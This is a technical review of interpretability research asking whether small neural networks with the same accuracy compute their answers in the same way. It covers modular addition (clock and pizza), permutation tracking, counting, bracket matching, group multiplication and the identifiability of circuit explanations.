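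Constant attention still allows some spread even though its heads give both inputs the same weight, probably because the transformer has a side path around the heads. The formulas in Zhong and colleagues' appendix show that the second number's embedding is also added directly to the heads' output. The ReLU layer therefore receives the transformed sum plus an extra copy of the second embedding, so the two inputs do not have exactly the same effect.

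The researchers used a statistic called the *maximum mean discrepancy* to compare the types of network on the preferred pairs and on Zhong and colleagues' two measures, gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance. The statistic is 0 for two identical distributions and rises as they become easier to tell apart.

| Networks compared | Preferred pairs | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
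|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Adding and constant attention | 0.097 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Adding and learned attention | 0.124 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Joining and learned attention | 0.172 | 1.236 | 1.099 |
| Adding and joining | 0.289 | 1.347 | 1.249 |

The value of 0.034 comes from the table in the paper's appendix. The caption of the corresponding figure gives 0.024 for the same comparison, with no explanation of the difference. With either value, the two kinds of attention are the most similar pair.

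However, every difference in the table is statistically significant, including all those between constant and learned attention. Significance alone means little here, because the test on preferred pairs used 20,000 points from each distribution, enough to detect very small differences. The 0.775 gap on gradient symmetricity is harder to dismiss. The paper's text describes the two kinds of attention as very close under all metrics, but its table labels this gap a "very strong difference".

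The discrepancy mostly reflects how cleanly two sets of scores separate, not how far apart they are. Adding networks have a larger discrepancy with constant attention than with learned attention, yet the paper describes the actual scores for constant attention as closer to those of adding networks. The scores for constant and learned attention overlap substantially, and neither measure classifies every network correctly. Gradient symmetricity therefore seems to detect a systematic difference between the two kinds of network, with many borderline cases.

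The cause of that difference is also uncertain, because the learned-attention networks were trained with three times the learning rate and 25 times the weight decay of the constant-attention ones. Zhong and colleagues used the same training settings at every attention rate, so their experiment is a better test of attention's effect.

### Clock-like logits without a clock

The paper also interprets Zhong and colleagues' measures differently. Adding networks and joining networks score at nearly opposite extremes, so the researchers argue that both measures only detect whether each neuron's two phases match.

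The mathematics of simple neurons supports this. When the phases match, some neurons respond most strongly to the pair (a, a), but none respond most strongly to a pair of opposite numbers, which makes the pizza's logits depend on distance. When the phases are independent and cover all combinations evenly, every pair has neurons that respond most strongly to it, whatever its distance. Their contributions add up to a multiple of cos w(a + b − c), the clock logit, with no distance factor. A joining network can therefore produce the clock's logits without multiplying the two embeddings.

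Zhong and colleagues' boundary between pizza and clock could then be one between matched and unmatched phases. The boundary would still be real, but networks on the clock side would not have switched to adding angles. The researchers suggest that a learned-attention network's scores depend on how far its neurons depart from matching phases and how well its frequencies complement each other. This could explain many of the intermediate networks, but not Model B, which has a high distance irrelevance even though the phases in the group they examined were closely aligned.

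### Counting holes

The simple neuron model does not describe every neuron after the first layer, so for deeper networks the researchers compared shapes by counting their holes. The *Betti numbers* of a shape count its separate pieces, its loops and its enclosed hollows. A disc has the numbers (1, 0, 0), a circle (1, 1, 0) and a torus (1, 2, 1). A network provides only scattered points, so the researchers used persistent homology, which joins points within a given distance of each other, gradually increases that distance, and records which holes remain over a wide range of distances.

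The analysis covered 100 networks of each type with one, two and three hidden layers. In the first layer, adding networks and both kinds of transformer mostly had discs, and joining networks had tori. From the second layer on, the adding networks and transformers had either discs or circles, while the joining networks went directly from a torus to a circle. Constant and learned attention gave nearly the same results, except that learned attention produced fewer discs in the later layers.

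The first-layer result is further evidence against a pure clock, which would have a circle there. The logit results do not distinguish the clock from the pizza. On a single frequency, the pure clock's logits place every pair on a thin ring. The pizza's logits also form a ring, but a very thick one, because the distance from the center varies with a − b and falls almost to zero for nearly opposite numbers. The rings differ only in thickness, and both have one piece and one loop, so their Betti numbers are the same.

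The hole in the pizza's ring is also so small that the method can miss it. The paper reports discs in some networks' logits and attributes every case the researchers checked by hand to a missed hole.

*The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations*, a shorter abstract by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, concludes that clock and pizza are equivalent representations because their topology and geometry match. Having the same number of holes is necessary for equivalence but not sufficient, since shapes with the same number of holes can still carry different information.

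### Criteria for the same algorithm

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "algorithm". Zhong and colleagues identify the pizza algorithm by its logits. McCracken and colleagues use the word for the whole network's strategy, and note that earlier work used it for the computation at a single frequency. The later paper compares the shapes of intermediate representations.

Computer science has no standard definition of when two algorithms are the same. In *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* (2009), Andreas Blass, Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich argue that algorithms cannot be defined as classes of equivalent programs. They find no suitable equivalence relation, partly because people's judgments of sameness depend on their purposes.

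The attention rate shows one way such a relation could fail. Two networks with attention rates of 0.50 and 0.51 could easily count as running the same algorithm, and so could networks at 0.51 and 0.52. But equivalence carries over from step to step, so if every small step preserves the algorithm, the networks at 0 and 1 also share it, however different they are.

Causal abstraction is a more practical test because it requires researchers to state the algorithm first. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed it for neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). The test has four steps.

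1. Write down a simple algorithm with named intermediate variables.
2. Match each variable to some part of the network's activity.
3. Run the network on one input, but replace that part with the activity it has on a second input.
4. Check that the output changes as it would if one made the same replacement in the algorithm.

If the outputs agree for all such replacements, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Two networks share an algorithm, at the chosen level of detail, if the same simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of both.

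On a clock face with a single circle, the test would distinguish a pure clock from a pure pizza. Suppose the network is adding 1 and 3, and researchers replace its intermediate point with the one for 10 and 6, which also sum to 4. In a clock, the output doesn't change, because both pairs have the same point. In a pizza, the answer is still 4, but its logit falls from 0.87 to 0.5. If the replacement comes from 1 and 7 instead, the clock's answer becomes 8, while all twelve of the pizza's logits become zero. Neither the paper by Zhong and colleagues nor the later geometry paper includes this experiment on Models A and B.

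The result of a test like this depends on how researchers are allowed to match variables to activity. If both inputs can still be recovered from a network's activity, a complicated enough formula can calculate a + b from it, change the sum and convert the result back into activity. Without a limit on such formulas, almost any algorithm would pass. Researchers therefore need to restrict the matching, for instance to linear formulas.

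### Which claims survive

The logits of Models A and B differ, as Zhong and colleagues said. But logits don't reliably reveal the steps that produced them. Joining networks can have clock logits without multiplying anything, and Yip and colleagues studied a pizza network whose logits fit the clock formula better than the pizza formula.

The intermediate quantities of the two models are more alike than Zhong and colleagues supposed. In the neuron groups examined so far, the ReLU layer of both models mainly receives the midpoint of the two embeddings. This does not fit the claim that learned-attention networks complete the clock's angle addition before the ReLU layer. However, it has not been established that the two kinds of network are the same in every important respect, because learned attention adds second-order terms and nobody has shown that Model B would work without them.

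In its abstract, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, describes both architectures as containing both patterns, with pizza-like neurons in the first layer and clock-like waves in later layers and the logits. On this account, both kinds of network compute the midpoint as a step towards the clock's wave in a + b. This fits the findings of Nanda and colleagues, who showed that their network computes and uses such waves but did not show at what point the waves are complete.

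The joining networks are a clearer case of a different algorithm. Their first layer keeps a and b separate, so (1, 3) and (3, 1) give different points on the torus. On the disc, these pairs give the same point, and no later step can recover the order. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* nevertheless treats all four types of network as one solution, because they compute the same map from a torus to a circle through different intermediate representations. But that map is modular addition itself, which every accurate network computes. If an algorithm is a sequence of intermediate quantities, then networks that reach the same result through different quantities use different algorithms.

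The paper also proposes a new version of the universality hypothesis, in which networks learn either a universal shape or a linear projection of it. This claim is fairly weak for the first layer, because a layer that takes weighted sums of circular embeddings always produces a projection of the torus. But the claim excludes the clock's circle, since no weighted sum of the separate coordinates of a and b gives the cosine of w(a + b).

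The case for a single algorithm is strong at the level of the template, whether or not any network uses a pure clock. Later work has extended the template to other tasks. In *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure*, McCracken, Hilgert and colleagues (2026) studied networks that learn to add lists of numbers position by position, each modulo a prime. They report that these networks use a multidimensional form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks will use exact or approximate cosets for every kind of group multiplication, partly because other researchers found coset-based circuits in networks that combine permutations.

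Other researchers still count the clock and the pizza as separate algorithms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, cites them as evidence that several algorithms can solve one task. In the same section, it credits the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem with unifying the known algorithms for addition. The two claims are consistent if "algorithm" means the computation at one frequency in the first and the whole network's strategy in the second.

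## Counting, state tracking and other tasks with several solutions

Researchers have also found accurate networks with different internals on tasks that don't involve circles, so this variety isn't limited to modular addition, where circles can be combined in many ways. In some of these tasks, the difference affects the networks' answers on unusual inputs, while in others it doesn't show in the answers.

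### State tracking by composing permutations

Following a chess game or the variables in a computer program requires tracking a state that changes step by step. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied a simple version of this problem. The network reads a list of rearrangements, or permutations, of a row of objects and has to give the current order after each one. Three objects have 6 possible orders and five have 120. The five-object version is especially useful for research because many other state-tracking problems, such as evaluating logical expressions, can be translated into it.

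The researchers trained language models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sequences of 100 permutations. The models fell into two groups, and the researchers found no evidence that either group used the obvious method, which is to apply the permutations one at a time. A transformer that applied one per layer would need about 100 layers. The researchers also found no evidence that the models used a method for three objects that needs only a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is.

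The first group used an *associative algorithm*. Permutations can be grouped in any way as long as their order stays the same, so the algorithm can combine the first with the second and the third with the fourth, then combine the two results.

1. In the first layer, each position combines its own permutation with the one before it.
2. In the second layer, it combines two such pairs, so the result covers four permutations.
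3. Every further layer doubles the number covered. Seven layers can cover 128 permutations, more than the 100 in a sequence.

The second group used a *parity-associative algorithm*. Every permutation can be built from swaps of two objects. A given permutation can be built in many ways, but the number of swaps is either always even or always odd, and this is called the permutation's parity.

1. In the early layers, the network works out whether the sequence contains an even or odd number of odd permutations. This gives the parity of the current order and rules out half of the possibilities, leaving 3 of 6 or 60 of 120.
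2. The network then finds the correct order among those that remain, combining information by repeated doubling as in the associative algorithm.

In parity-associative models, the internal representations of the six possible orders of three objects formed a triangular prism, with the even-parity orders on one triangular face and the odd-parity orders on the other. The models differed in which even order sat opposite which odd order, so models within this group still did not share a single representation.

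Li and colleagues could read the parity from the early layers of parity-associative models with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's activity. In associative models, they could read it only from the final layer, or not at all. Parity-associative models also had early attention heads that attended mainly to odd permutations. With three objects, the clearest of these heads favored odd permutations at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with about 3% for the highest-scoring head in an associative model.

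Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to about the training length, so testing on ordinary held-out sequences could not distinguish them. On longer sequences, accuracy dropped steeply in both, but associative models generally stayed accurate at greater lengths. Parity-associative models still got the parity right at lengths where they no longer got the exact order right, while associative models lost both at the same length.

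The difference can appear early. The researchers trained five GPT-2 models on gradually longer sequences, and all five had perfect accuracy after training on length 25. The two that learned the associative algorithm could already handle length 50, but the three that learned the parity-associative algorithm could not.

Changing only the order of the training examples sometimes changed which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models were split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms. Pythia models pretrained on ordinary text usually learned the associative algorithm, while those that started from random weights usually learned the parity-associative one. Model size made little difference.

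Li and colleagues could also influence which algorithm the models learned by first training them on another task. Models first trained to predict parity learned the parity-associative algorithm, including pretrained Pythia models that would normally have learned the associative one. Models that started from random weights always learned the associative algorithm if they were first trained to predict the next item in artificial documents where some permutations tended to occur together. Documents with completely random permutations had no effect. Earlier training can therefore determine how a network solves a new task, even if its final accuracy is the same.

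The researchers describe their evidence for each algorithm as necessary but not sufficient, and they expect the real mechanisms to be more complicated. In the experiments on what determines which algorithm a model learns, they classified models by their accuracy on sequences of different lengths and did not examine each model's internals. Both algorithms also use the same doubling procedure, and at a coarse level one could describe the second as the first with a shortcut for parity.

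### Counting by comparison or by inventory

In the permutation task, the same architecture could learn either algorithm, but in the counting task from *Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2024), the architecture often allows only one. The network reads a sequence of letters and has to output, for each position, how many times that letter occurs in the whole sequence. For A, B, D, D, B, B, the correct output is 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3. The main experiments used sequences of 10 letters from an alphabet of 32.

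The networks had one layer, which mixed the embeddings of all the letters and then passed the result at each position through ReLU neurons. The researchers describe two strategies, which are easiest to follow when the embeddings of different letters are at right angles and have length 1. This requires embeddings with at least as many entries as the alphabet has letters.

*Relation-based counting* uses attention to compare letters. In one version, every sequence starts with an extra token whose embedding is the sum of all 32 letter embeddings.

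1. Each position gives an attention weight of 1 to every occurrence of its own letter, 0 to every other letter and 1 to the start token.
2. The network adds up the embeddings with these weights, along with the position's own embedding.
3. It measures how far the result points in the direction of the start token. The start token contributes 32, the position's own embedding 1 and each occurrence of the letter another 1. In the example above, the total is 34 for A, 35 for D and 36 for B.

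The count now depends on a single number, so one hidden neuron is enough to read it.

*Inventory-based counting* does not need to compare letters during mixing.

1. The network averages the embeddings of all the letters in the sequence. The average contains information about how often every letter occurs.
2. It adds the embedding of the letter at the current position, to mark which count is needed.
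3. The hidden layer has one neuron for each letter of the alphabet. Each neuron measures how much of its letter is present, subtracts 1 and outputs zero if the result is negative.

At a position with the letter B, the neuron for B receives 1 from the marker and 3/6 from the average, and outputs 0.5 after the subtraction. The neuron for D receives only 2/6, so it outputs zero. Multiplying 0.5 by the sequence length, 6, gives the correct count of 3. This strategy needs at least 32 hidden neurons for 32 letters.

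Embedding size, hidden width and the way the network mixes the embeddings therefore all help determine which strategy is possible. The table shows which strategies are possible when embeddings have at least 32 entries. Softmax is the standard step in attention that makes the weights at each position add up to 1.

| Mixing method | One hidden neuron | At least 32 hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | neither | inventory |
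| Attention with softmax, no start token | neither | inventory |
| Attention without softmax | comparison | either |
| Attention with a start token | comparison | either |

In the second row, attention with softmax can still compare letters, but counting is a problem because the weights always add up to 1. If all the embeddings share a component for counting, that component has the same size after mixing, whatever the letters are. A start token avoids this because it does not need to be counted, so its share of the attention can vary with the count.

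Trained networks matched these predictions closely. A network with a start token, softmax and only two hidden neurons reached 99.9% accuracy. Two networks that could only use the inventory strategy reached 99.5% and 100%. To check how the networks worked, Behrens and colleagues fed artificial mixtures of embeddings into the hidden layers. The predicted count followed the start token's share of the mixture in the first network, and the share of the letter marked for counting in the other two.

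These accuracies are too close to show which strategy a network uses. The networks differ mainly in their internal workings, although those that fall short of 100% may also make different mistakes. It is less clear what networks do when both strategies are possible. The researchers examined the hidden-layer weights of such networks and found signs that the two strategies might be mixed, but they could not tell which one the networks used.

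Shorter embeddings can also work, even though the letters' directions then overlap and interfere. The answer is a whole number, so the network can still count correctly despite some error. Softmax reduces the interference by making the weights for unrelated letters very small. The researchers prove that with softmax, the required embedding length grows only with the logarithm of the alphabet's size, provided the network can calculate precisely enough.

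### Matching brackets

A computer program can check whether brackets match by keeping a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. It adds each opening bracket to the stack and removes it when the matching closing bracket arrives, so it accepts [()] but rejects ([)]. Earlier researchers found attention heads that seemed to work this way, since they focused on the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

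In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how common stack-like attention patterns are. They trained small two-layer transformers on sequences with two types of bracket, nested at most four deep. All the networks chose the correct closing bracket at least 97% of the time on new sequences of the same kind, but most did not have these attention patterns.

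The patterns also differed greatly between networks that started from different random weights. The researchers compared 40 networks on one sequence of 16 brackets by summing the squared differences between their attention weights. The average difference between two networks was 2.20 when the networks received position information and 2.27 when they did not, compared with 2.85 for random attention patterns. It dropped to 0.24 when the researchers fixed the first layer so that it passed on only the type and depth of each bracket.

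A transformer can match brackets without keeping a stack because completed pairs can cancel out. In the sequence ([], the square pair is complete, so the next closing bracket has to match the opening round one.

1. The first layer represents each bracket by its type and depth.
2. The second layer adds up contributions from all the brackets, with every opening bracket and its partner contributing equal and opposite amounts. Only the unmatched brackets remain in the total.
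3. The rest of the network finds the deepest unmatched bracket in this total and chooses the closing bracket of the same type.

Wen and colleagues call the required cancellation the *balance condition*. They prove that, under some technical assumptions, a two-layer transformer whose first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth must satisfy it to predict optimally at every length. If a completed pair left even a small remainder, the remainders from enough repetitions of that pair would outweigh the unmatched brackets.

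Many attention patterns satisfy this condition. The simplest gives every bracket the same weight, so a picture of it would contain no information about the task. Networks trained with attention fixed this way had accuracy above 99%.

This result shows that attention patterns are a poor guide to the algorithm, but networks with different patterns may still use the same one. For example, two networks could cancel out completed pairs with different attention weights and differ only in their circuits. A network that followed a stack would differ more clearly from one with uniform attention, because it would select one bracket instead of adding up all of them.

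The networks trained in the usual way did not fully satisfy the balance condition. They had trained on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets, and they did much worse on sequences of 400 to 500. Among networks with the fixed first layer, those that violated the condition more tended to be less accurate at these lengths. Wen and colleagues then added a penalty that discouraged a network from changing its predictions when completed pairs were placed in front of a sequence. The penalty reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long sequences. As in the permutation task, networks with near-perfect accuracy at the training lengths still differed on inputs outside the training range.

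The researchers also prove that, for any one chosen weight matrix in a large enough random transformer, setting some of the transformer's weights to zero can almost always produce two networks that share that matrix but compute different functions. Inspecting that matrix alone therefore cannot show which function a network computes.

### Recurrent and image-generating networks

Recurrent networks read their input one step at a time and feed their own activity back into the next step. Neuroscientists use them as models of the brain, so it matters whether a trained network's solution is typical. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks, which included remembering the last signal on several channels and tracking a position from movements. Among networks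 that performed similarly, they compared weights, changes in activity over time and behavior on unfamiliar inputs.

More complex tasks made the networks' activity more alike but their weights more different. Larger networks were more alike in all three respects. Whether solutions converge as tasks become more complex can therefore depend on whether one compares activity or weights.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, by Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune and colleagues (2025), compares small networks that draw the same pictures but were found in different ways. Each network calculates the color at every point in a picture from the point's coordinates. The original networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained new networks by gradient descent to produce the same pictures, then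 drew the output of every hidden neuron as an image.

The evolved network for a picture of a skull had an orderly structure, in which changing one weight could open or close the mouth without changing the rest of the face. In the trained network, similar changes distorted the picture in ways that did not correspond to parts of the skull. The researchers call such a representation *fractured*, because it splits up things that belong together, and *entangled*, because it mixes things that should be separate.

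The two networks draw almost the same picture, so they differ almost entirely in their internals. This difference matters in practice only when someone modifies the networks or trains them further. The researchers suggest that large models may have the same problem, but their direct evidence comes from a few small networks that each draw one picture.

### Two readings of group multiplication

In all these cases, the researchers compared networks by a common method. When different teams use different methods, it is harder to know whether they have found two algorithms or described one algorithm twice. This problem arose with networks that learn to combine two permutations into one. This task is an example of group multiplication, as is modular addition. Five objects have 120 permutations, which form 14,400 ordered pairs, so researchers can again test a network on every pair.

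Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks on this task and concluded that the networks multiply matrices. Their explanation relies on a *representation*, which assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices for two permutations gives the matrix for their combination. The simplest useful representation assigns the number 1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones. Another, the standard representation, uses 4×4 matrices. The proposed algorithm has three steps.

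1. The network looks up the matrices for the two inputs, a and b.
2. It multiplies them to get the matrix for the combined permutation.
3. For each possible answer c, it multiplies this matrix by the one for the permutation that undoes c, then adds up the entries on the diagonal. The total is the logit for c. It is highest when c is correct, because undoing the right permutation leaves every object where it started.

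For modular addition, the matrices describe rotations and the logit is 2 cos w(a + b − c), so the clock algorithm is a special case.

In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, the two representations described above explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Replacing the real logits with this approximation lowered the loss by 70%. They also recovered the matrix for the combined permutation almost exactly from the hidden neurons. Removing the part of the activity that encoded this matrix in the standard representation ruined the network's performance.

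The researchers found the same general pattern in networks trained on seven different groups, but which representations a network used, and how many, varied with its random starting weights. They took this as evidence for *weak universality*, in which networks share general principles, and against *strong universality*, in which networks learn the same features and circuits.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the setup with five and six objects and reached a different conclusion. For most hidden neurons, each input permutation contributed one of only a few distinct values to the signal the neuron received before the ReLU. These values corresponded to cosets, which are sets of related permutations, such as all those that move the object in place 5 to place 1.

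One example is a neuron that helps determine whether the combined permutation moves the object in place 5 to place 1. The first permutation moves this object to an intermediate place, and the second moves the object in some place to place 1. If these two places are the same, the object from place 5 ends up in place 1. The neuron adds two values, one for each permutation.

| Place | Value if the first permutation moves the object here | Value if the second fills place 1 from here |
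|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

The sum is zero only if the two places match. A nonzero sum means that the object does not end up in place 1, but the ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. With enough neurons to check all 25 combinations of starting and final places, the network can identify the combined permutation. Other neurons use different cosets, including the even and odd permutations.

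Stander and colleagues tested this account by changing 128 trained networks. If the account is right, reversing the sign of one input's values should destroy the matches, while reversing both should preserve them. Accuracy fell to 0% in the first case and stayed at 100% in the second. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value should make every neuron a better detector, because it would then respond to negative sums too. This change reduced the loss even though the networks had never trained with it. The matrix account gives no reason to expect that reduction.

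They also argue that coset circuits would produce most of the evidence for matrix multiplication. They prove that, for the kinds of cosets they observed, the number of cosets two permutations share correlates with the logits the matrix account predicts. Apart from the simple case of even and odd permutations, they found no evidence that the networks store or multiply the matrices.

The two accounts are closer than this dispute makes them seem. A permutation of five objects can be written as a table with five rows and five columns, in which a 1 shows where each object goes and every other entry is 0. The table's 25 entries are the 25 combinations of places. These tables form a representation, made up of the standard representation and a constant part. Multiplying two of them involves checking whether the intermediate places match, as the neurons in the example do. A network made of these neurons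 would therefore contain the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues recovered, even if no part of it carried out a separate matrix multiplication.

The accounts are still not equivalent in general. Stander and colleagues point out that there are many more kinds of coset than basic representations, so cosets and representations do not match one to one. Circuits based on the same kind of subgroup were linked to different representations in different runs. Under the matrix account, these would be different circuits, although they behave identically.

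The coset account describes individual neurons better and correctly predicts what happens when researchers alter them. The matrix account still describes much of the logits' structure, and it connects this task to modular addition. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a third description, the ρ-set circuit (ρ denotes a representation), as part of a unified account. The paper tests it with compact proofs, which use an explanation of a network to guarantee a minimum level of performance with less computation than checking every input.

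McCracken and colleagues count coset circuits as another instance of their template for modular addition. In work on modular addition, Zhong and colleagues applied the same measurements to clock and pizza networks and got different results. The matrix and coset accounts, by contrast, came from two teams whose networks had the same design, task and perfect accuracy, so the disagreement between the accounts is not evidence that the networks used different algorithms.

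## Which tests separate solutions that accuracy cannot

The two teams that studied group multiplication disagreed partly because they tested their networks in different ways. Six kinds of test can separate networks with the same accuracy. The table orders them by the access they require, from a network's answers alone to control of all its weights. The last column distinguishes off-training differences (different answers on other inputs), score differences (the same answers but different logits or robustness) and internal differences (the same logits but different internals).

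| Test | What researchers need | Differences it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs | the network's answers | off-training |
| Full logits | the score of every possible answer | score |
| Input gradients | the embeddings and weights | score, some internal |
| Removing frequencies or neurons | the ability to edit the network | score (robustness), internal |
| Replacing intermediate quantities | the ability to edit its activity, and a proposed algorithm | internal |
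| Further training on a related task | control of all the weights | internal |

### What each test can establish

Testing on new inputs takes the least work and clearly separates memorizing from generalizing networks. Sager and colleagues found four learning rules that fitted the training pairs but left held-out accuracy near zero for 15,000 epochs, while their other rules led to grokking. They could also tell the two outcomes apart from the weights alone, because the memorizing networks kept much more weight in directions that don't affect the training answers. But this measure needs full access to the network, and it did not predict the outcome among networks trained with the same rule. In modular addition, new inputs can't separate networks that answer every pair correctly, because there are no other pairs to test.

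The logits can still differ at that point, but comparing them requires a baseline, because networks trained in the same way from different random starts also have different logits. Sager and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.446 between the logits of two networks trained with the standard rule, and 0.427 to 0.467 between those of networks trained with different rules. Without the baseline, the correlations between networks trained with different rules might look like evidence of different algorithms.

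Input gradients contain information that the logits lack. With p = 59, the inputs occupy only 59 points in the space of possible embeddings. Two networks could have identical logits at all of these points but respond differently to small movements away from them. The borderline scores on gradient symmetricity persist in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, which uses all 59³ combinations of inputs and answers, so they are not the result of Zhong and colleagues sampling only 100.

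Removing parts of a network shows which parts it depends on, if researchers also remove random parts for comparison. When Sager and colleagues deleted the six strongest input frequencies from networks trained with the standard rule, held-out accuracy fell to 19%, compared with 62% when they deleted six random frequencies. The strongest frequencies clearly matter more, but deleting any six would have caused much of the damage.

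The result of removing part of a network also depends on what replaces it. In some of the networks, 20 to 50 neurons were active on every input and added a constant to all the logits. Setting these neurons to zero changed the correct logit considerably, so they seemed important. But setting them to their average activity changed accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the answer.

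Replacing an intermediate quantity with its value from another input is a more specific test than removing neurons. It can show whether a network uses that quantity the way a proposed algorithm requires, even when two networks have identical logits. The sign reversals of Stander and colleagues worked similarly. Researchers need a precise hypothesis to run such a test, but not to remove neurons.

Further training can reveal differences that have no effect on the current task. Sager and colleagues continued training copies of the same grokked networks with either the standard rule or equal signals, then taught both versions subtraction. The version with equal signals took 1,052 epochs to learn it, compared with 608 for the version with the standard rule. But slower learning does not show that the algorithms differ, since spare neurons can account for much of the gap.

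### Good fits and clock-like scores

A formula can fit a network's logits well even if the network follows a different one. The clock formula's 81% fit to pure pizza logits, for example, follows from the extra factor in the pizza formula,

D = |cos(w(a − b)/2)|.

If one approximates either formula by a multiple of the other, the share of the variance explained is

(average of D)² / (average of D²) ≈ (2/π)² / (1/2) = 8/π² ≈ 0.81.

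Each formula explains the same share of the other's variance because that share is their squared correlation. Sager and colleagues confirmed this with artificial logits, where pizza waves also explained 0.81 of the variance in a clock. A fit of about 80% to either formula therefore cannot distinguish between them.

A better test is to fit the clock formula and then see how much more variance the pizza formula explains. For an artificial pizza, it added 0.19, all the variance the clock formula had left unexplained. For random noise, it added 0.001, since extra terms always fit a little by chance. For the trained networks, it added at most 0.0012, about what chance would produce.

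Even this test only establishes the pattern in the logits. The clock formula explained 98% of the variance in Yip and colleagues' main network, whose neurons work from the midpoint of the two embeddings. Adding the pizza formula could have explained at most another 2%, a gain well above noise but easy to dismiss as unimportant.

Similarly, a clock-like distance irrelevance score does not prove that a network uses attention to multiply its inputs. The networks of Sager and colleagues have no attention layer, yet they all score at least 0.976, compared with 0.85 for Model B.

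A high score means only that the variation in the correct logit is unrelated to the difference between the inputs, a − b. With p = 31, a lookup table whose correct logits varied at random would score about 0.98, so a high score doesn't show that the network uses circles. A low score is more informative because it occurs only when the correct logit depends on a − b.

### Many valid explanations of one network

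The circuit that researchers find can also depend on how they search, although the tests assume that a network has one correct explanation. Sager and colleagues pruned networks with 2,048 hidden neurons that they had trained with equal signals. Greedy pruning, which chooses each removal by its effect on accuracy, left 138 to 229 neurons. Removing neurons in order of their outgoing weights, smallest first, left 1,692 on average.

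*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem systematically. It borrows the term *identifiability* from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. The paper calls an explanation of a network identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen criteria.

They used networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. They looked for explanations in two ways.

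- **Starting with a circuit.** They tried every combination of neurons and connections, deleted the rest of the network and checked whether the remaining part still gave the right answers. There were 85 such circuits. They then interpreted each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose output matched the neuron's activity. On average, each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations.
- **Starting with an algorithm.** They wrote down two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They tested each match by replacing activity, as in causal abstraction. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 valid placements between them.

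This gave more than 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons. To see how the number can grow, suppose a neuron adds the two inputs, so its activity is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if researchers count any activity above 0 as "on", and AND if they count only activity above 1. Both readings match the neuron's activity perfectly, and each neuron with such a choice multiplies the number of explanations.

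Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with different logic gates and network sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, but the decline stopped at about four gates.

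They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't list all its circuits, but they found 3,209 in its last few layers. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

These counts do not mean that a network runs thousands of algorithms, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in different neurons as two incompatible explanations. They also require only that a circuit give the right answers, which is a weak test for a function with four possible inputs. The counts for the larger experiments, however, are too low because the researchers skipped circuits that kept most of the network.

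More seriously, two different algorithms both passed the replacement test, so passing does not show which algorithm a network uses. The causal abstraction test for whether two networks share an algorithm has the same weakness, since both networks might pass for several algorithms. Failing is more informative because it shows that the chosen neurons do not represent the proposed quantity.

Two explanations can also differ even when the networks are identical. One team could explain the XOR network with the first algorithm, and another could explain an exact copy with the second. Comparing two networks therefore requires testing the same set of explanations on both.

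### Replies to the identifiability problem

One way to choose between competing explanations is to take the simplest, such as the circuit with the fewest parts. Méloux and colleagues found that this did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that a different explanation should be rejected just because it uses one more neuron. They see more promise in stricter causal criteria that require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and justify anything it leaves out.

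Another reply is that explanations don't have to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Researchers who only want to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so. This is reasonable for many purposes, but it doesn't settle whether two networks compute their answers the same way.

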